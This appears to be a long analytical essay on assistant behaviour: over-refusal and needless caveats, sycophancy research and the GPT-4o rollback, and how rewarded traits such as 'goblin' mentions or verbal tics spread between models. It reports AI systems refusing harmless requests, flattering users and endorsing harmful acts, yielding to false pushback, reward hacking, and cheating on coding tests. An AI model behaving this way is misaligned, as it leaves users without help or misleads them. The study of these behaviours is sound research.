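*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 single-message user prompts from WildChat. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those prompts may have been harmful, so the rates of needless refusal may be lower. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but its summary doesn't include rates.

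An assistant can have a low refusal rate and still give needless warnings. Under the OR-Bench labels, a complete answer with three paragraphs of disclaimers counts as a direct answer. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* also uses a finer scale, from a direct answer (1) through hedging or partial help (2) to a refusal that scolds the user or ends the conversation (5). But a 2 is for answers that hold something back, so a complete answer with needless warnings would probably get a 1.

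Anthropic comes closer to measuring unwanted warnings by looking for "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that these were slightly more common than in Sonnet 4.6, while sycophancy was markedly lower. The measure concerns tone, so it would probably miss a polite but unnecessary "consult a specialist" at the end of an answer about the Berlin Wall.

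### Medical disclaimers have become rarer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 common medical questions, three times each, in early 2025. They looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor, so their figures cover boilerplate disclaimers rather than relevant warnings.

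Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

The decline was less steady than the yearly averages suggest. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the yearly figure is a simple average of that year's nine models, the other eight averaged just over 1%, so most developers' models had nearly stopped giving these disclaimers.

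The remaining disclaimers were rare where a mistake would do the most immediate harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, the category that would include the question about the sachet. Across all the models, the rate was 14.1% for symptoms and treatment, 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for medication.

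Disclaimers followed risk more closely when Sharma and colleagues showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. The models gave more disclaimers for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo gave them for 34% of mammograms overall, but for 52% of those most suggestive of cancer.

The paper reports that disclaimers on images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure looks like it has a misplaced decimal point. The paper's rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%, mostly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays. Averaging the 2023 rates the same way gives about 20%, which matches the published figure. Disclaimers on images therefore seem to have fallen by about half.

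More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers on images (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have removed disclaimers as their models improved, but newer models also tend to be more accurate, so both trends could follow the release date. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine the cause because companies don't publish how they control disclaimers. They also tested the models outside the companies' consumer products, whose system prompts might have restored some of the caution.

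### Should assistants give caveats generously?

The argument for generous caveats is that an assistant doesn't know who is reading. Most people who ask about the sachet could safely follow a short answer, but a few drink heavily, have liver disease or have already taken other tablets. If a warning takes each of 10,000 readers five seconds to read, it takes about 14 hours in total, which is worth it if it prevents one case of liver damage.

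Sharma and colleagues make this case for medicine as a whole. They argue that people may mistake fluent answers for advice that a clinician has approved, and that even an accurate model can't replace a professional. They want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is and how likely the reader is to misunderstand. They measured how often models give disclaimers, but didn't test whether patients make better decisions after reading one.

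With Fable 5.1, the claude.ai system prompt raised the share of harmful requests handled safely by 4.86 percentage points, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.34 points. If real requests resemble those in the test, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, the needless refusals the prompt causes will outnumber the harmful answers it prevents. The prompt could still be worthwhile, because one harmful answer may do much more damage than one refusal. However, Anthropic grades harm strictly. Many of the responses it marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer.

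The main objection to generous caveats is that readers stop paying attention to warnings they see everywhere, and with good reason. Suppose 5% of medical answers carry a serious risk. If an assistant puts the same warning on 99% of its answers, whatever the risk, the chance that a given warning matters is still 5%. If it warns in 90% of the risky cases and only 5% of the others, the chance rises to nearly half. But this selective assistant also gives no warning in one risky case out of ten, and generous caveats are meant to prevent such omissions.

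Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to the first situation, with disclaimers in 99% of its answers about test results, but that figure doesn't establish whether readers ignored them. Cautionary phrases had almost no effect on PRISM ratings. People may have skimmed past them, or they may have read them and not minded. Votes and ratings record only which answer people liked, so an answer could lose a vote because of a warning that stopped someone from taking a second dose.

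Extra text can also do harm when the risk is real. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's responses to people at risk of suicide or self-harm tended to be too long and roundabout, which could overwhelm someone who is struggling. Some of the longer ones also validated people's fears about seeking help while trying to persuade them to seek it. So the system prompt that told Claude to direct people to professionals also told it to be concise where appropriate.

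## Why do assistants agree with and flatter their users?

People tend to give slightly better ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings can teach an assistant to agree. Assistants also become sycophantic for other reasons, such as being trained to sound friendlier. It is hard to say which cause matters most, partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours that don't always occur together.

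### False claims, pushback, conduct and praise

An assistant may agree with a false claim, for instance by answering "Yes" when someone asks whether the Berlin Wall fell in 1991. It may give the correct year but abandon it as soon as the user objects. It may endorse the user's conduct, for example by telling someone who read their partner's private messages that they were right to trust their instincts. It may also call an ordinary poem exceptional.

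An assistant can contradict a user and flatter them in the same sentence. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it endorses their conduct while rejecting their claim. Cheng and colleagues give this example of "social sycophancy", by which they mean affirming users' actions, perspectives and self-image. A test that only counted agreement with stated claims would miss this kind of flattery.

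A model's tendency to agree with a false claim can also differ from its tendency to give in to pushback. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small, older models under several kinds of pressure. An objection with no argument was the least effective for two of them, changing 10.7% of Mistral's usable answers and 0.8% of Gemma's. Llama gave way about as often to such an objection (38.6%) as to a user's wrong opinion (32.8%).

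Researchers who study pushback usually count "regressive" changes, from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy across the stages of training, uses objections that escalate in four steps: a simple denial, a claim of authority, a justification and a citation. It has separate tests for agreement with opinions and for social sycophancy.

A model may change its answer when a user merely asks again, so a change after a challenge isn't always a concession. To distinguish concessions from unstable answers, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs each challenge with a control conversation that differs only in the user's line.

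### The first broad evidence

Most early tests of sycophancy used artificial prompts in which users stated their views before asking a question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more natural tasks.

Researchers asked AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes adding "I really like" or "I really dislike" the text. The feedback became more positive or negative to match, although the text was the same. When users questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if they said they weren't sure. When users attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants analysed it under that name without correcting them, though they could identify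 the real poet when asked.

Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They fitted a regression to these comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

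Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. More truthful answers were also preferred more often, and truthfulness conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

To test that conflict directly, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the plain corrections didn't explain why the user was wrong, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as ranked by another reward model. The Claude 2 reward model usually preferred corrections that included an explanation, so part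 of its apparent preference for agreement was probably a preference for fuller answers. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still preferred the sycophantic answer to an explained correction 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also preferred corrections with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up, and the misconceptions weren't their own beliefs to defend. Some probably just found the wrong argument convincing.

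Optimising for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of 32 answers reduced how often the answers agreed with a user's false belief or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Answers were less sycophantic still when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave more feedback biased towards users' opinions and repeated more of their mistakes. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were only part of the cause.

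### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a sycophantic update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the answers supportive but insincere.

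In its second post, three days after the rollback finished, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including the new reward for thumbs-up ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Giving more weight to users' thumbs ratings could increase flattery even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points from a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. Flattery loses 0.14 points overall if the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but gains 0.10 if the two signals are weighted equally. With an optimisation pressure of 5 and a base policy that flatters half the time, ideal training would reduce flattery to 33% of answers under the first weighting and raise it to 62% under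 equal weighting.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI also didn't require models to be tested for sycophancy before release. It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

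Those signals were a poor check on this update because the A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training.

The case is good evidence that changing the rewards can quickly make a commercial assistant more sycophantic. It doesn't show how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread.

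### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested how 11 models, including GPT-4o, respond when people ask for advice about their own behaviour. They used general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature, and posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the writer. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of these posts and endorsed the harmful acts in 47% of cases.

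In the paper's headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps rather than a relative increase. In general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart puts the models' average 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated.

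The rates also count only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user did. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers to general advice requests. When the models took a side, it was usually the user's, but they often didn't take one.

Three experiments then tested the effect on people. In two of them, a total of 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight turns. Everyone then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship:

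| Experiment | Felt more in the right after endorsement | Less willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smaller when the dispute was real, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about it. The study measured intentions rather than later behaviour, but the participants' letters to the other person showed a similar effect. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the AI, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

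The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't separate the effect of endorsement from that of disapproval. A critical reply may have made some people more apologetic than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral reply because people often interpret neutral replies as approval.

Participants judged the dispute differently depending on whether the reply endorsed them. A friendly tone made no significant difference to their judgements, and neither did being told that the reply came from an AI. They trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

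Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted them more. In two of the experiments, they were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Some called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

This preference seems stronger than the one in HUMAINE, where a more sycophantic answer won only about 53% of comparisons that would otherwise have been even. The two results are compatible, because the assistant probably had little to agree with in most HUMAINE conversations, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were all in a dispute where an assistant could take their side.

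### What happens when developers make a model warmer

Training for a friendly tone can make a model less accurate even when nobody rewards it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers, without using a reward model or preference data.

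The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, collecting 439,792 observations. On plain questions, the warm versions' share of wrong answers was higher than the originals' by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine.

The same study's abstract reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 percentage points. These are well above the average for any of the four tests, so they must come from particular models or conditions. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different measure. For example, if a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27.4%, close to the average increase, its accuracy falls from 80% to 72.6%, which makes it about 9% less accurate.

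The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. Their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user suggested a wrong answer, but it was also 7.43 points higher when the user suggested no answer. So only about 3.6 of the 11 points seem to come from extra deference to the user.

Emotional messages widened the gap in error rates between warm and original models. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, even if they stated no false belief, but fell to 5.24 points when they expressed admiration for the model. The smaller gap is odd if warm models simply tell friendly users what they want to hear.

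To test whether training a model on any new style would increase its errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models to give cold, concise answers, using the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models' shorter answers don't explain their extra errors, because the gap with the originals was still 6.99 points after an adjustment for length.

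The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except for the smallest model, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A developer who checked only those tests might not notice that the new tone had made the model less reliable in conversation.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that models learn both habits together. Developers of commercial assistants may prevent this with more elaborate training. But system prompts that asked a model to be warm also reduced its accuracy, though less consistently.

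### How sycophantic are the assistants of 2026?

Recent models do very well on simple tests of sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models copied a user's opinion, retracted an answer under pushback or accepted a false premise. It found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method, and concluded that the test had become too easy for leading models.

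Longer conversations still cause trouble. *FIGS* (2026) scores multi-turn conversations from 1 to 4 and counts a 2 or above as a failure. With its baseline prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in about 64% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy, and Claude Fable 5.1 in about 49%. The most severe failures were rarer and differed more between models:

| Model | Conversations with the most severe score |
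|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% |

These are results on conversations designed to expose sycophancy, so they don't tell us how often ordinary users encounter it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, from researchers at Meta, tested 14 somewhat older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received single messages that made a claim and were written to encourage agreement. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

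Information about the user made every model more agreeable. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text wasn't the cause. This partly supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the profiles were synthetic and assistants' real memories are often messier.

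### When is it right to agree?

The Meta team labelled each claim before judging the response, so that justified agreement would not count as sycophancy. An assistant should agree with a valid claim and challenge a refuted one. Many other claims are contested, rest on religion or moral values, or describe personal experiences that nobody else can check. If a user writes that they felt humiliated at work, the assistant can acknowledge the feeling without agreeing that their manager meant to humiliate them.

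Assistants are sometimes right to give way to pushback, because an objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 10% of an assistant's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If the assistant was 90% sure of its answer, an objection should lower that to about 64%, so it should keep the answer but check it again. If it was only 60% sure, its confidence should fall to about 23%, and it should probably change its mind. An assistant that never gave way would get a perfect score on a test that counts only changes from right answers to wrong ones, but would never accept a valid correction.

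The Reddit test has the same weakness. Readers blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts, so an assistant that always blamed the writer would have got a perfect score.

*FIGS* guards against this with a second set of conversations that tests "calibrated validation", meaning whether a model can still give users appropriate support. A prompt that told models to be factual made Gemini 3.8 Flash much less sycophantic, but it also removed some agreement that users should have received. Gemini's failures on the second set rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.9% to 25.5%.

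### Are people's votes the main cause?

If human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, people should favour agreement even when the user is wrong. The Meta team looked for this in three preference datasets, using a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Winning answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Winning answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
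| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The researchers consider this preference weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They conclude that the evidence undermines the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

One reason to be cautious about that conclusion is that even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. If a reward model gave agreement a bonus matching that win rate, training with optimisation pressure of 5 would raise the more agreeable answer's share from 50% to about 85%. The bonus for agreement itself may be smaller, since agreeable answers can also win because they are correct.

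The other reason is that Chatbot Arena doesn't fit the pattern well. Its voters favoured agreement by 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. The second figure is uncertain because it may rest on little more than 100 comparisons. In HH-RLHF the margin for invalid claims of this kind was 3.4 points, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

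This difference may depend on who judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions, so when an answer excuses someone's behaviour, the voter is often that person. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only judged the answers as if they had made the request. The difference would fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Cheng and colleagues' participants also gave higher ratings to replies that took their side. However, the datasets differ in many other ways, including the models that wrote the answers and the subjects people discussed.

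Training could make an assistant agree too readily even if raters prefer agreement only when it is justified. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters will usually prefer answers that agree, because those answers are correct. A reward model that can't check the facts may then learn to reward agreement itself. This is the same pooling problem that leads assistants to put headings on quick answers.

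Automated judges can also push assistants towards agreement, without any human votes. The Meta team searched for values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, then had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention agreement, but the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and again with a rubric for the opposite value.

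After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on their opposites. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. For 20 values picked at random, the direction varied.

The gap of about three points is small compared with the overall rate of nearly 40%, which suggests that the model was already sycophantic before this training began. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning. Human preferences may still be a cause, because Meta had already used preference data to train the Llama model that the experiment started from. That model's sycophancy could have come from the preference data, from the sample answers it had learned to imitate, or from the text it originally learned to predict.

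Imitation is a plausible source of sycophancy, since the warmth study increased it without any votes. The GPT-4o update suggests that rewards still determine how much of that tendency remains, because OpenAI had limited it until the balance of rewards changed. Most likely, models learn to be agreeable from human writing and sample answers, and preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit. To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers would have to test the same model before and after every stage, with separate tests for false claims, pushback, conduct and praise.

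## Why does a trait rewarded in one setting appear in others?

A trait that developers reward for only one kind of request can appear in others for two reasons. An assistant uses the same parameters for every request, so training for one setting can change its behavior in the rest. Developers also train new models on older models' answers, which pass on the older models' habits. OpenAI suspected both causes when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins.

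### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. The check included two words that a safety researcher had noticed. Since the model's launch in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give a starting rate, so "goblin" may still have been rare.

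GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who chose "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

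A playful prompt explains some of that difference, but it doesn't explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared answers from its reinforcement learning that used the creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, but a small bonus could have been enough. With an optimisation pressure of 5, a bonus of 0.2 points makes a rare word about 2.7 times as common.

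OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared in answers without it. OpenAI found that during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The two rates can still be far apart. For example, if both quadrupled, mentions might go from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100 with the prompt, but from 1 in 8,000 to 4 in 8,000 without it.

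In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with these words.

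As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

### Transfer within a model, and recycling between models

The model uses the same parameters with and without the Nerdy prompt, so making "goblin" more likely in a playful answer about black holes can also make it more likely in a serious one.

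Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, as we would expect if the reward had applied in both settings, so transfer is a good explanation. However, OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward, so something else in the training could have raised both rates.

A rewarded trait can spread when a model's answers are reused as training data. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them mentions goblins even before it receives any reward.

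Suppose a word initially appears in 1 answer in 1,000, and each round of preference training makes it 2.7 times as common. The word never gets beyond 0.27% of answers if every new model starts from clean data, but it reaches about 2% after three generations if each model starts by imitating the previous one perfectly.

It's unclear from GPT-5.5 which route mattered more, because its fine-tuning data contained creature words and it may also have trained on the faulty reward, which OpenAI hadn't yet identified. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train one model on the recycled answers without the reward, and another with the reward but without the recycled answers.

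A model trained on another model's answers may pick up a trait even when the answers that visibly show it are removed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained "student" models on the answers of "teacher" models with known quirks, such as flattery, and measured how often the students confessed to the quirk under questioning. Filtering out the training samples that displayed the quirk did not significantly change how often they confessed. In one case, only six samples, less than 0.02% of the data, had displayed it. Because the test measured confessions rather than the quirk itself, the effect on ordinary answers could be smaller.

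A model can pass on a trait through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges with different preferences, such as for elephants or tigers, scored the same answers. The researchers split the reward into the average of the two scores and a part based on their difference. Training on the average alone still taught the model the required format, but no longer passed on the judge's preference. The part that carried the preference made up only a few per cent of the variance in the reward. An automated judge could therefore spread its habits without writing any of the training answers. Reward models' scores are also known to depend partly on which model an answer sounds like.

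OpenAI's account is a plausible case of both routes, but it doesn't show how common they are. The company hasn't published absolute rates, the number of datasets it audited or data that outsiders could check. It also chose to write about a case it had solved. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to trace because the word is rare and irrelevant to most requests. An increase in headings or caveats would be much harder to attribute to one reward, since many people like headings and some caveats are necessary.

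### Overused words and punctuation

Researchers have studied many ordinary tics too. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that keeps recurring with little connection to what the text needs.

Models from different developers share many tics. *Antislop* (2025) compared the output of 67 models with human writing and listed the 120 words that each model overused most. "Flickered" was on the list for 98.5% of the models. One company's reward can't explain this overlap. The models may have learned from similar text, from raters with similar tastes, or from one another's answers.

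Preference training is the most often suspected cause. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They checked news, Wikipedia, research abstracts and several regional varieties of English, and found no source in which the words were nearly as common. This doesn't rule out training data as the cause, because OpenAI keeps its data secret. Their experiment on whether people prefer the words was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of "delve".

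In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base version of Llama 3.2 3B and a version trained further with fine-tuning and DPO continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the further-trained one, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between two abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words that had increased and one with few. They recruited participants from the Global South to resemble the workforce that labels training data. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

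That preference is real but very weak. Under the Bradley–Terry model it is worth about 0.1 points, which at an optimisation pressure of 5 would raise the odds of the wordier version by about 60%. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would require a pressure of about 35 even if that one word accounted for the whole 0.1 points. People chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word that had increased most. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stuck out, so earlier raters might have liked it more. But something besides preference training probably contributed, such as the sample answers the second model also learned from.

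Researchers can study this more closely in open models with saved versions from several training stages. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked each successive version of OLMo 3.1 32B 200 times to "pick a word". Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays by Llama 3.1 8B. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which rejects one idea to assert another.

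| Feature | Model | Base model | After sample answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "serendipity" | OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 14% | 7% after DPO, 2% after further reinforcement learning |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | Not measured | 0 |
| "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin | Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 | Lowest | Higher | Highest |

The model used "serendipity" more often after it was trained on sample answers, and less often after later training. Part of the increase may reflect the model learning to answer requests, which base models don't reliably do. Only 395 of the 2.15 million sample answers contain the word, so the model wasn't just copying a common one.

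The evidence on em dashes is weaker, since the base model's rate comes from four dashes in about 8,000 words. Freeburg found that finished assistants vary widely, from 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1 and 9.09 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.43 for GPT-5.4 and none for Llama. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so several of these assistants are within the human range. GPT-5.4 used fewer em dashes than the human average while its mentions of goblins were increasing, so one habit can fade as another grows.

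Freeburg argues that models learn to use em dashes from Markdown, a code for formatting web text in which dashes separate items, and that preference training then strengthens or suppresses the habit. But the study has no before-and-after comparison for a model whose em dash use increased. Old books in the training data could also be the source, or raters could like punctuation that looks educated. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which studies medical preprints, leaves open whether the cause is edited prose in the training data, rewards for clarity, or both.

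There is some direct evidence that rewards can produce this habit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training an assistant for mental-health conversations and adding penalties for new faults as they appeared. A penalty for em-dash asides between nearly every clause was added at step 152, and one for over-explaining why a technique works was added at step 162.

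"Not X, but Y" fits the preference explanation best. Winning answers were more likely than losing ones to contain it, by 14.7% in Tülu 3's preference data and 26.5% in OLMo 2's. Three of the five reward models Peng and colleagues tested also preferred it to the same content in the order "Y, not X", even when the contrast wasn't needed. Yet ten of their twelve open models, including versions from before and after training, used the construction less than people do, while the five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people. Public preference data therefore may not explain why commercial models use it so often, and the study didn't retrain any model to test the cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the same habit in English to human feedback, but describes this as an inference from research on single words.

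### Can good habits spread too?

Transfer can also be useful. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI examined whether good behaviour could spread in the same way, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote synthetic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

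They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, which covered areas including deception, sycophancy, health advice and cheating on coding tasks. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations fell significantly.

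In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of those gains were significant. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A third model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations, so overlap in subject matter can't explain the gains.

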